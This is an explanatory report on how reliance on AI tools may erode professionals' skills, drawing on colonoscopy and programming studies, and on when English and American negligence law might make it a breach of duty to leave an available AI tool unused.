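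*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work. A trainee who has always had the AI may never acquire the skill, which a before-and-after comparison of experienced staff can't detect. Trainees and experienced staff may also learn where the AI tends to go wrong. A radiologist could become worse at reading scans alone but better at spotting her software's typical mistakes, and a test of her unaided reading would show only the loss.

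Older evidence comes from airline pilots, who spend much of a flight supervising automated systems. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew with the automation on, by hand, and by hand with only raw instrument data, while the researchers counted significant deviations from speed, altitude or course. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that some cognitive skills, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, had weakened, while other skills remained relatively intact. Bainbridge had worried about both kinds of skill. The study was small, but its result is a concern for doctors and lawyers, whose work is more like tracking a position than handling the controls.

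### A drop in detection in Poland

The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy. A doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen.

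Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on or off. They compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to let the endoscopists get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

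Before AI was introduced, endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, and detection fell at all four centres. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that endoscopists who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was on, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

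The researchers compared the two periods without randomisation, so something else may have changed between them. The later patients included more men, which should have raised detection, but were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The records lacked a reason for the examination in 37% of cases, which limits how well any adjustment can correct for differences between the patients.

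The number of diagnostic examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that this workload, and not the AI, might explain the decline. But the number rose mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for patients on the waiting list. Some of the new examinations presumably replaced screening examinations that the count leaves out, so the endoscopists' total workload may have grown much less than the number of diagnostic examinations. The suspension is a bigger problem for the comparison of patients, since those from the waiting list may differ from earlier patients.

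The results on days with AI give a further reason for doubt. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, more than on days without AI but less than before the software arrived. Yet AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average in a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. Either the endoscopists had become less attentive on all days or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, and the data can't show which. The decline was also uneven, as five female endoscopists did 27% of the later examinations without AI but accounted for about two-thirds of the shortfall. Their detection rate had been unusually high before (37.5%), so some of the fall may be a return to a more normal level.

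If the drop is real, a lapse of attention is a more plausible cause than a loss of skill in the strict sense, since people with decades of experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months. The growths they missed were probably minor, because the number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change.

Even a lapse of attention would affect the interpretation of other trials. Many trials of AI in colonoscopy compare examinations with and without it. If doctors in the comparison group have become used to AI, they may perform worse without it than they once did, which would make the software look more useful than it is.

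### Studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 Norwegian endoscopists who performed 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian and Polish rates in the table are not directly comparable.

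| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI clearly helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they used it. After they stopped, their detection rate was about the same as at the start, adjusting for which endoscopists did the examinations. The experienced group's rate did not change significantly. Individually, six endoscopists got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

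Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the researchers from the Polish study, point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), casts some doubt on this explanation. It observed a hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. According to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the analysis covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change.

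These reassuring results also have weaknesses. The Norwegian study didn't count polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a loss confined to small growths, like the one the Polish data suggest. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. In both studies, endoscopists may have improved with practice over two or three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the Polish finding as a signal, its label for results from a single study or a design open to confounding, and that seems the right level of confidence.

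### Skills that people never acquire

Randomised experiments give clearer results for learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. All of them could search the web, and half could also ask an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. They did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

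The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person supervising an AI most needs. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI learned more because they had more errors to fix, a median of three compared with one for those using AI.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
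|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

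The groups are very small, and the programmers chose how they worked, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions. The experiment also lasted about an hour, and the paid volunteers did not need Trio for a job. It shows that people can finish a task with AI without learning much from it, but not whether they would catch up over months at work.

Two other studies also suggest that the way people use AI matters. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help was cheaper. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly,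 except those who appeared on the rosters of two elite contests. The paper interprets this exception as a sign that the contests' qualifying rounds select people who use AI alongside practice and exclude those who use it instead of practicing. The data are observational, so another possible explanation is that the elite users were more talented and needed less practice.

Neither these results nor Shen and Tamkin's prove that AI is eroding skills across a profession. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that this is hard to establish because controlled experiments can measure learning but are small, and the plentiful data on how people use AI at work cover only what people produce with it.

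### What a loss of skill does to joint decisions

In an earlier example, a radiologist raised accuracy from an AI's 90% to 91.3% by correcting 40% of its errors and wrongly changing 3% of its right answers. If she loses skill and corrects only 25% of the errors, while still wrongly changing 3% of the right answers, accuracy falls to 89.8%. She no longer meets the override condition, and the hospital would get more accurate readings from the AI alone. She could not tell this from her screen, because she would still override the AI now and then and would still be right fairly often.

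Lost skill also matters when the AI is unavailable. Bainbridge noted that operators who are highly practised with computer-generated displays may be in serious trouble if an emergency takes the displays away. An outage at an AI supplier could leave every radiologist in a hospital without the software at once, so none of them could ask a colleague whose software still worked. If malpractice law drove doctors out of diagnosis altogether, as some legal scholars fear, there would be no doctors able to take over when the AI failed.

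### Could some skills be allowed to lapse?

Professions have given up skills before. A developer interviewed for *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) mentioned calculators, and few people regret that accountants no longer add long columns by hand. An expert commenting on the Polish study for the Science Media Centre (2025) summed up one side of the debate over lost skills as "who cares if more cancer is identified", and the other as the concern that a biased, unsupervised AI could make mistakes on a massive scale.

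Arithmetic gives the first side some support. If AI raises detection by 8 points when it is on, and doctors' detection falls by 6 points when it is off, patients as a whole are better off as long as AI is on for more than about 43% of examinations. If the 8 points come from comparisons with doctors whose detection had already fallen by 6, the gain over their original detection is only 2 points, and AI must be on for more than three-quarters of examinations. An outage that affects 1% of examinations would not change the balance in either case. But where AI adds nothing for experienced doctors, as in Norway, there is no gain to offset any loss.

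The calculator is a poor comparison for most current AI, though, because it hardly ever makes a mistake and nobody employs an accountant to catch its errors. A hospital that keeps a radiologist to check an AI can't let her ability to read scans lapse. Shen and Tamkin similarly expect that programmers will have less need to remember the exact syntax of commands, but will still need to read code and find errors.

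Whether a profession needs a fallback when its AI fails depends on whether its work can wait. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown on failure for processes that are simple and cheap to stop, but an aircraft in flight has to be kept stable. A screening clinic can postpone a day's mammograms, but an emergency department has to read a stroke patient's scan right away, so somebody there has to be able to read it without AI.

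### Keeping skills in use

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. The medical equivalent is regular work without AI, and the evidence for it is mixed. At the Polish centres, almost half of the examinations after AI was introduced took place without it, yet detection in those examinations still fell. The Japanese hospital had a similar mixture and saw no decline. Neither study compared such a mixture with constant use of AI, so the Polish endoscopists might have done even worse without their AI-free days.

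Working without AI also has a downside for patients. In Norway, inexperienced endoscopists found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI and 31.9% before they had it. Experienced ones gained nothing from it, so their AI-free days would have done patients little harm. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving the software to trainees first, because they benefit most. Trainees are also most at risk of never learning to manage without it. The medical news site the limbic, in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, quotes an editorial whose writers feared the software could become a crutch for trainees and hide a lack of skill until someone removed it. They also asked whether, or when, trainees should have access at all.

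One answer is to require trainees to reach a set standard unaided before they use AI. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that a complete ban may be unnecessary, because people who asked for explanations scored far better than those who asked for finished code. But a trainee in a hurry will probably ask for the finished answer. Tests without AI would show who had learned the skill, and the Codeforces data suggest that such tests can distinguish between people whose AI-assisted work looks the same. Making help cost more might also reduce reliance on it, since people in the puzzle experiment asked for help less often when it cost them more.

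Bainbridge recommended simulators when hands-on work is impractical. A simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she advised teaching general strategies for solving problems. She also noted that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. By the same reasoning, a radiologist whose AI rarely errs most needs training on its typical mistakes. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, a 2026 review, also recommends such training for endoscopists.

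Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in random order. Until researchers run them, an employer can at least track how well its staff work unaided. An endoscopy unit can already measure this by its detection rate on days without AI. A law firm would have to create a measure, for instance by having its lawyers review a few contracts a year without AI and comparing what they find with a list of known problems.

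## When is it negligent to leave an available tool unused?

Working some days without AI may help a radiologist keep her skills, but a patient whose cancer she misses on one of those days could ask why she had switched the software off. If he sues, the court has to decide whether she fell below the standard of a reasonably competent radiologist. Few cases about AI have reached the English courts, so lawyers reason from older cases in which someone did not use an available drug, radio, eye test or monitor.

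### The English tests

The leading English case on professional negligence is about an unused precaution. In 1954 John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy at Friern Hospital in London without a muscle-relaxant drug, and the convulsions caused serious fractures. Some doctors gave relaxants routinely, while others avoided them because of a small risk of death. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

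Courts now apply the *Bolam* test to other professions. The responsible body of professional opinion that supports the defendant can be a minority, so a patient could prove that most radiologists use AI and still lose a claim against one who did not.

*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1998) limits this defence. A nurse twice called a senior doctor to see two-year-old Patrick Bolitho, who was struggling to breathe, but the doctor did not come. Patrick later stopped breathing and suffered brain damage. The doctor said she would not have put a tube into his windpipe even if she had come, so the House of Lords had to consider whether that would have been negligent. Expert witnesses disagreed. The Lords held that a judge may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, and that experts who defend a practice must have weighed its risks against its benefits and reached a defensible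 conclusion. They expected judges to reject expert opinion only rarely, and the claim failed.

*Marriott v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1999) is one of the rare cases in which the defence failed. A man who had been unconscious after a fall went home from hospital and remained unwell. His general practitioner visited about a week later, examined him and left him at home. A few days later he collapsed with bleeding inside his skull. The doctor's expert thought leaving him at home was acceptable because the risk of such bleeding was very small. The trial judge disagreed because the consequences could be disastrous and a hospital that could investigate was available, and the Court of Appeal upheld the finding of negligence. But nobody disputed the value of hospital investigation, so the case offers little guidance on when a professional must adopt something new.

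Courts judge professionals by what they should have known when they acted, so timing matters when a tool is new. In *Crawford v Charing Cross Hospital* (1953), the Court of Appeal cleared an anaesthetist who had not read a *Lancet* article, published some months earlier, about the kind of injury his patient suffered. Lord Justice Denning thought that a doctor need not read every article, but that ignoring a series of warnings might be negligent. By that reasoning, a single promising trial of an AI system would not oblige radiologists to use it, but several trials followed by professional guidance might.

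### American courts and common practice

American courts do not usually let an industry's habits decide whether a defendant took enough care. The classic example is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, met a gale off New Jersey and lost two barges. With radio sets, the tugs could have received a weather warning in time to take shelter, and the trial judge found them unseaworthy because the owner had not supplied any.

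Most other owners didn't supply radio sets either. According to the excerpt of the opinion that Whitney reprints for an economics course, only one line did, and the others relied on their crews, whose private sets were "partly a toy". Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, because an adequate set cost little and gave great protection. In his view, a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He added that courts may require some precautions even if everybody neglects them.

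A radio is a closer parallel to AI advice than most of the devices in these cases, since it gives the captain a forecast and leaves the decision to him. But the ruling is narrower than Hand's famous sentences suggest. At least one line had already adopted radios, so Hand did not need to condemn a universal practice. The barges were also unfit for the voyage, and the trial judge had held each tug liable for only half the damages for its lost barge.

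Courts traditionally treated doctors more leniently than tug owners, asking only whether they had met the standard of their own profession. The best-known departure is the Supreme Court of Washington's *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had consulted two ophthalmologists since 1959, and they blamed her complaints on her contact lenses. One of them first measured her eye pressure in October 1968, when she was 32 and had already lost almost all her peripheral vision to glaucoma. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people that age had the disease.

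The jury found for the doctors, but the Supreme Court of Washington reversed the verdict and held them negligent as a matter of law. The test was simple, harmless and relatively cheap, and the court thought the one patient in 25,000 deserved the same protection as people over 40. Three judges agreed only with the result. Justice Utter, writing for them, found it illogical to call doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He thought the court was really imposing something close to strict liability, which means liability without fault, and he was willing to do so openly.

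The state legislature reacted to the decision in 1975 by passing a law that required a patient to prove that the doctor had not exercised the skill, care and learning "possessed" by others in the profession. An earlier draft had said "practiced" instead of "possessed". In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the majority of the Supreme Court of Washington relied on that change to hold that the *Helling* rule had survived. The two dissenting judges pointed to a legislative report stating that the bill was a response to *Helling*. The majority itself called *Helling* an unusual case and its rule a limited one.

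*Gates* also casts doubt on the medical premise of *Helling*. The *Helling* court believed in 1974 that the pressure test involved no judgment and would certainly have detected the disease. Elisabeth Gates, aged 54, had the test, which gave a borderline result and later a reading in the high range of normal. Witnesses testified that pressure in early glaucoma can move between normal and abnormal within a day. She became functionally blind after her doctors failed to carry out two other simple tests. *New perspectives on glaucoma screening* (1981) reported that only about one in ten people with raised pressure has glaucoma, and concluded that pressure tests are justified for screening only alongside visual field tests. The *Helling* judges had therefore overrated the pressure test when they made it compulsory as a matter of law, and judges could overrate an AI system in the same way if their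 evidence came from a single favourable trial.

A court can also leave the decision to a jury, as the highest court of the District of Columbia did in *Washington v. Washington Hospital Center* (1990). A healthy woman suffered catastrophic brain damage during routine surgery in 1987, allegedly because a breathing tube went into her oesophagus instead of her windpipe. A carbon dioxide monitor could have revealed the problem in time, but the hospital had not supplied one. The jury found the hospital negligent, and the court upheld the finding. Not every hospital had such monitors, but professional standards encouraged them and an expert testified that many hospitals had them. The hospital's own head of anaesthesia had also requested them, warning that the hospital would otherwise fall short of the national standard.

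The hospital was liable for not providing equipment that its clinical staff could not have been expected to buy themselves. The same would often be true of AI. The court held only that a jury could reasonably find that this hospital needed a monitor in 1987, given its size and type and what comparable hospitals were doing.

American medical law has since moved further towards reasonableness. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics whose summaries of the law many courts follow, approved its first such summary, or restatement, on medical malpractice. It defines reasonable care as the skill and knowledge that similar providers regard as competent, but lets a jury find that a customary practice falls short. A restatement binds only the courts that adopt it. In states whose courts adopt this one, a patient harmed because a provider did not use an AI tool will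 have an easier argument than in states that still treat custom as conclusive, though the patient will still need expert evidence.

Manufacturers face a stricter comparison. In *Chown v. USM Corp.* (1980), the Supreme Court of Iowa distinguished custom (what an industry was doing) from the state of the art (what it could feasibly have done). A manufacturer that did no worse than its competitors may therefore still be liable if a safer design was feasible. This rule concerns product design, so it would apply more naturally to a maker of scanning equipment than to the radiologist who uses it.

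### Putting numbers on the duty

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), another case about a barge, Hand expressed the reasoning as a formula. The barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, $B$, with the probability of the accident, $P$, multiplied by the size of the loss, $L$. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

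$$B < P \times L.$$

Where a precaution makes an accident less likely without preventing it altogether, $P$ is the reduction in probability.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI tool costs £4 a scan. Its false alarms add another £3 a scan on average, for instance because one more patient in 100 returns for a £300 test. The tool prevents one missed cancer for every 2,000 scans, and a missed cancer causes a loss of £100,000. The burden is £4 + £3 = £7 a scan, and the expected loss avoided is £100,000 ÷ 2,000 = £50 a scan. Under the formula, a department that leaves the tool unused is negligent by a wide margin.

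With everything else fixed, the duty disappears if the tool prevents fewer than one missed cancer in about 14,300 scans, if the loss from each missed cancer falls below £14,000, or if the total burden exceeds £50. The table gives some ways this could happen.

| Change to the example | Burden per scan | Loss avoided per scan | Duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £7 | £50 | Yes |
| The supplier charges £50 a scan | £53 | £50 | No |
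| The cancers are slow-growing, so each miss costs £12,000 | £7 | £6 | No |
| A second radiologist already catches nine in ten of the cancers the tool would find | £7 | £5 | No |
| The tool also leads staff to miss one cancer in 2,200 scans that they would have found | £7 | £4.55 | No |
| A clinic with 1,000 scans a year pays a further £50,000 a year to run the tool | £57 | £50 | No |
| A hospital with 25,000 scans a year pays the same £50,000 | £9 | £50 | Yes |

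The row about cancers that staff miss because of the tool matters most for AI. In 1932, nobody argued that a radio made a captain worse at watching the sky. But Yan Chen's team at Nottingham found that readers detected far fewer of the cancers the software had missed when they used it than when they read without it. Anyone who counts the tool's successes in the formula also has to subtract these losses.

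Real figures are less clear than invented ones. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI group had about one fewer interval cancer per 4,800 women. If each cost £100,000, the loss avoided would be £21 a scan, still above £7. But the difference could be due to chance, so an expert could honestly testify that the loss avoided might be zero. The software also saved so many readings that the burden of using it could be negative. A hospital that ignores such a saving may be wasting money, but a patient could not sue over that alone, because it doesn't harm them.

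Courts seldom calculate this way. Hand conceded in a later case that the quantities can hardly ever be measured, and many people object to putting a price on life or sight. The majority in *Helling* did not accept that the rarity of glaucoma could decide the case, although the formula might have supported their decision. If blindness is valued as a $500,000 loss, one case in 25,000 people gives an expected loss of $20 per person, and the formula would favor a test that costs less than that, including the follow-up of false alarms.

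English judges consider the same factors without multiplying them. In professional cases they do this mainly through *Bolitho*, which requires experts who defend working without a tool to show that they compared its risks with its benefits. If the loss avoided is £50 and the burden is £7, the experts' view would be hard to justify. If the figures are £9 and £7 and both are uncertain, a judge would probably accept either view as logical, and the radiologist would win under *Bolam*.

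### The Taskforce's statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026 (4 Pump Court, *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026). Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, chairs the Taskforce. The Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* lists six drafters, led by Matthew Lavy KC, and eight experts they consulted.

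The statement is not binding, because it is neither legislation nor a judgment. Whittaker (2026), one of the eight experts, describes it in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* as neither legal advice nor a proposal for reform. It still carries weight, because English judges have directly adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*. The statement covers unintentional harm under private law, but not data protection or issues arising from public authorities' use of AI.

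In a passage quoted by Legal Futures, the Taskforce asks whether a reasonable professional with similar seniority and expertise "should have used AI" for the work in question. It says the answer will depend on any rules or guidance from professional bodies and on expert evidence about what competent professionals do. The Taskforce treats AI like any other tool a professional uses. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports that reasonable care will depend on the profession, the task and the situation.

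The Taskforce's wording leaves some room for argument. In the passage that the Law Gazette quotes, it refers to a task for which a professional exercising reasonable care "would have" used AI, not "should have". If the test is what competent professionals would do, a patient needs evidence that enough of them already use the tool. If the test is what they should do, the patient could argue, as the barge owner did in 1932, that the whole profession is too slow. English law lies between these positions, because under *Bolam* and *Bolitho* a court normally accepts a responsible practice but can reject one that has no logical basis.

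Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* sets out the Taskforce's three examples:

- A radiologist does not use an AI system that is extremely effective at identifying cancerous tumours and that could have been procured at a reasonable cost.
- An auditor does not use AI to help detect anomalies and fraud in a business with a very large number of similar transactions, where people could not in practice review each one.
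- A solicitor does not advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing large volumes of documents. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers risk being sued for failing to use AI* (2026) specifies that the solicitor works in the Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial disputes.

The radiologist's case is the closest to the Hand formula, since it mentions both effectiveness and cost. But a tool can identify most tumours by flagging nearly everything, so a court would also need to know how often it raises false alarms and how many of the tumours the radiologist would have found anyway. In an NHS hospital, the radiologist rarely decides what to buy. Clyde & Co note that an NHS trust has a *non-delegable duty* to its patients, which it cannot escape by leaving the work to somebody else. If the hospital never bought a tool that every comparable hospital had, the patient's stronger claim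 may be against the trust, as it was against the hospital in Washington.

For the auditor, coverage matters more than accuracy. If people can check only a sample of a million payments, most will go unexamined without the software, so even a mediocre detector might help. An auditor could reply that a well-chosen sample, or an ordinary program that flags duplicate payments, is enough. Leaving the software unused would be a breach only if competent auditors would regard those methods as inadequate for that business.

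The solicitor in the Taskforce's example only has a duty to give advice. A client who hears about the tool can still refuse it because of cost or confidentiality, and the solicitor has then done what the example requires. The client may also suffer a loss without any mistake in the review. If reviewing 200,000 documents by hand costs £300,000 and an AI-assisted review of the same quality would have cost £100,000, the client may have lost £200,000. The solicitor's example therefore depends less than the radiologist's on the AI being more accurate than a person.

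In *Gates*, the court recognized a medical version of the duty to advise, holding that the patient's doctors had to tell her about her raised pressure and the further tests available, whether or not they recommended those tests. A similar rule for AI would require a radiologist to mention a tool she had decided against using. That would be hard to apply to every piece of software on the market, so a court would probably limit it to options a competent professional regards as reasonable.

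Mondaq's *AI Liability* lists negligence for failing to use AI among findings that may surprise some people. The principle isn't new, since the claim in *Bolam* concerned a drug that the doctor didn't use. It is uncertain when any particular AI system will reach the point where no responsible body of professionals could logically justify working without it.

### Two ways to be liable

Vos had made the same argument two years before the statement, in a speech to professional negligence barristers, *Damned if you do and damned if you don't* (Vos, 2024). He compared a doctor who uses a cancer-detection tool wrongly with one who refuses to use it. He said that his earlier remarks about liability for not using AI had met with some surprise, and predicted that using AI would in time become a widely recognised practice in every profession. He also asked how anyone would decide that a professional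 takes due care by using a system that is 99% accurate but not by using one that is 95% accurate, a question the Taskforce's test leaves to expert evidence.

The Taskforce gives detailed guidance on using AI badly. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, sorts its examples for lawyers into six kinds:

- *Due diligence.* The professional uses a system for client work without investigating it properly, which is riskier still if the system is new or its provider untested.
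- *Understanding.* She doesn't know enough about the system to explain to the client, at least broadly, how it works.
- *Transparency.* She has AI assess the client's chances of winning and does not tell him. Telling him does not excuse careless work.
- *Confidentiality.* She puts confidential or privileged material into a system that is not secure.
- *Testing.* Nobody has tested the system enough to know that it suits the task.
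- *Oversight.* She passes on an output without reviewing it, or fails to look for errors and bias.

Sometimes it is a mistake to use AI at all. Mandagere reports that for claims about physical harm, the court may need to ask whether using AI was reasonable in the first place, as well as whether the defendant chose and tested it properly.

| | Using AI badly | Leaving AI unused |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant criticises | How the professional chose, tested, understood or checked the system | The decision to work without it, or not to mention it |
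| Comparison | How competent professionals use such a system | Whether competent professionals should have used one for this task |
| Typical defence | She made the checks that a responsible body of colleagues makes | A responsible body of colleagues works without it, for logical reasons |
| Useful records | Why she chose the tool, what she asked it and why she accepted the answer | Why she decided against it at the time |

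English courts have so far dealt mainly with misuse of AI. *The evolving standard*, by Vandercruyssen and Drawbell, cites *Ayinde* (2025), in which the High Court held lawyers responsible for the material they put before a court, including where AI may have helped to produce it. It also cites *Elden v HMRC* (2026), in which a tax tribunal placed responsibility for accuracy on the human who relies on AI. Neither was a negligence claim by a client, but both make it easy to predict how a court would treat a barrister who filed invented cases. It is harder to predict how a court would treat a barrister who refused to use an AI research tool.

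The duties of careful use also add to the burden of using AI. In the invented radiology example, if testing the software, training staff and checking its marks cost another £10 a scan, the burden would rise from £7 to £17, but the duty to use the tool would survive because the loss avoided is £50. If a research tool saves a solicitor an hour of reading but she needs 70 minutes to check its citations, she loses nothing by ignoring it unless it also finds things she would have missed. A tool whose output is quick to check will therefore probably become obligatory sooner than one whose output takes an expert as long to check as to produce. Vos expects that future systems may do work that people find hard, expensive or impossible to check, and he advises caution about any output that a human cannot evaluate.

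In their commentary on the Taskforce's draft, Hogan Lovells lawyers Vandercruyssen and Drawbell do not think that leaving AI unused will often be negligent today. They list reasons that may justify it, including confidentiality, data security, a client's instructions, regulatory limits, unreliability and cost. They warn that professionals must think these reasons through at the time, rather than raise a general objection to AI once a claim arrives. They add that guidance from a professional body is not a complete defence, because *Bolitho* allows a court to reject even a consensus.

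Clyde & Co likewise advise clinicians who do use AI chatbots to record why they chose the tool, what prompt they gave it, how they applied the output to the patient and why they agreed with it. A radiology department could follow both pieces of advice with little effort. If it declines a tool because a second radiologist already reads every scan, it should record that reason and reconsider the decision when the second radiologist leaves.

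## Does an AI that is more accurate on average create a duty to use it?

A radiology department may have good reasons for declining an AI tool, but they are harder to defend if the tool reads scans better than its radiologists do. Some lawyers think that greater accuracy will eventually be enough to create a duty. Their argument runs:

1. The AI makes fewer errors at a task than competent professionals make.
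2. It is available at a reasonable cost.
3. A reasonable professional uses the more accurate method when it is available at a reasonable cost.
4. So a professional who does not use the AI breaches her duty of care.

### The case for a duty

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) argues that American malpractice law will come to require machine diagnosis once it is demonstrably better than human diagnosis. "Better" here means that the system misses fewer cases without raising more false alarms, or raises fewer false alarms without missing more cases. A hospital without the system would then need a good excuse whenever a wrong diagnosis harmed a patient, and insurers would soon insist that hospitals use it.

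They expect this to happen faster than it did with other medical inventions. A new operation carries new risks, and surgeons have to learn it. A new scanner can cost up to $3 million. Diagnostic software needs little more than a digitised scan, which a clinic can send to a computer anywhere. Even scanners that expensive became standard for many conditions, because thousands of patients share the cost.

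X-rays are one precedent. In 1910 a Washington State court did not consider failing to take one clearly negligent. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to support a claim, and by 1961 the duty to X-ray injuries was well established. Automated defibrillators took about a decade to go from the first clinical articles to standard equipment for first responders.

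Froomkin and colleagues also report a case that suggests courts should be wary of moving quickly. Early studies suggested that electronically monitoring the baby's heartbeat during labour would halve deaths, intellectual disability and cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those hopes, but malpractice verdicts based on the technology continued.

### Why its proponents fear the result

Froomkin and colleagues predict such a duty but do not welcome all of its effects. Hospitals at first pay for both the software and the doctors, so they can save money only by employing fewer doctors. Each remaining radiologist has more machine readings to review, until she can do little more than glance at them, although she is still liable for the errors. Eventually hospitals and insurers may remove her from the process.

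That could harm the software too, because most diagnostic systems learn from images that human experts have labelled. If a manufacturer invented a scanner with sharper pictures, a radiologist could probably read them straight away, but the AI would need new labelled images. If the hospitals had stopped employing radiologists years earlier, few people would be able to label them. An old system can sometimes train a new one. For skin cancer, a clinic could photograph each mole with the old and new cameras, and give the new photo the label that the old system gave the old one. Doing the same with CT scans would expose large numbers of patients to extra radiation.

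A second danger arises if AI also chooses treatments. If it always recommends a certain drug for a certain cancer, doctors collect no new data on whether radiotherapy would have worked better, so people may not notice if the recommendation is wrong. Froomkin and colleagues argue that nobody could be confident that such a system would stay good or keep improving, though they do not claim that it must get worse.

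They propose changing the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a physician. They also consider a narrower rule, under which doctors must consult the AI but are liable for overruling it only if they are grossly negligent. Doctors would remain liable for failing to overrule it when they should have. The narrower rule would give later systems human decisions and their outcomes to learn from. But hospitals would lose much of the expected saving, and some patients would be misdiagnosed because their doctors felt freer to reject the AI's correct diagnosis. The data would also be useful for training only if the doctors were right in a fair number of the cases where they overruled the AI.

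This forecast is about a whole profession, and the early signs were mixed. Froomkin and colleagues quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton saying that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but they also quote a report that American applications to the specialty in 2017–18 were at their highest share since 2010. The forecast also depends on what the law requires. A duty to add AI to a doctor's reading keeps the doctor in work, so malpractice law would displace her only if courts accepted the machine's reading alone as sufficient care. Froomkin and colleagues expect that to happen once human review no longer improves the results.

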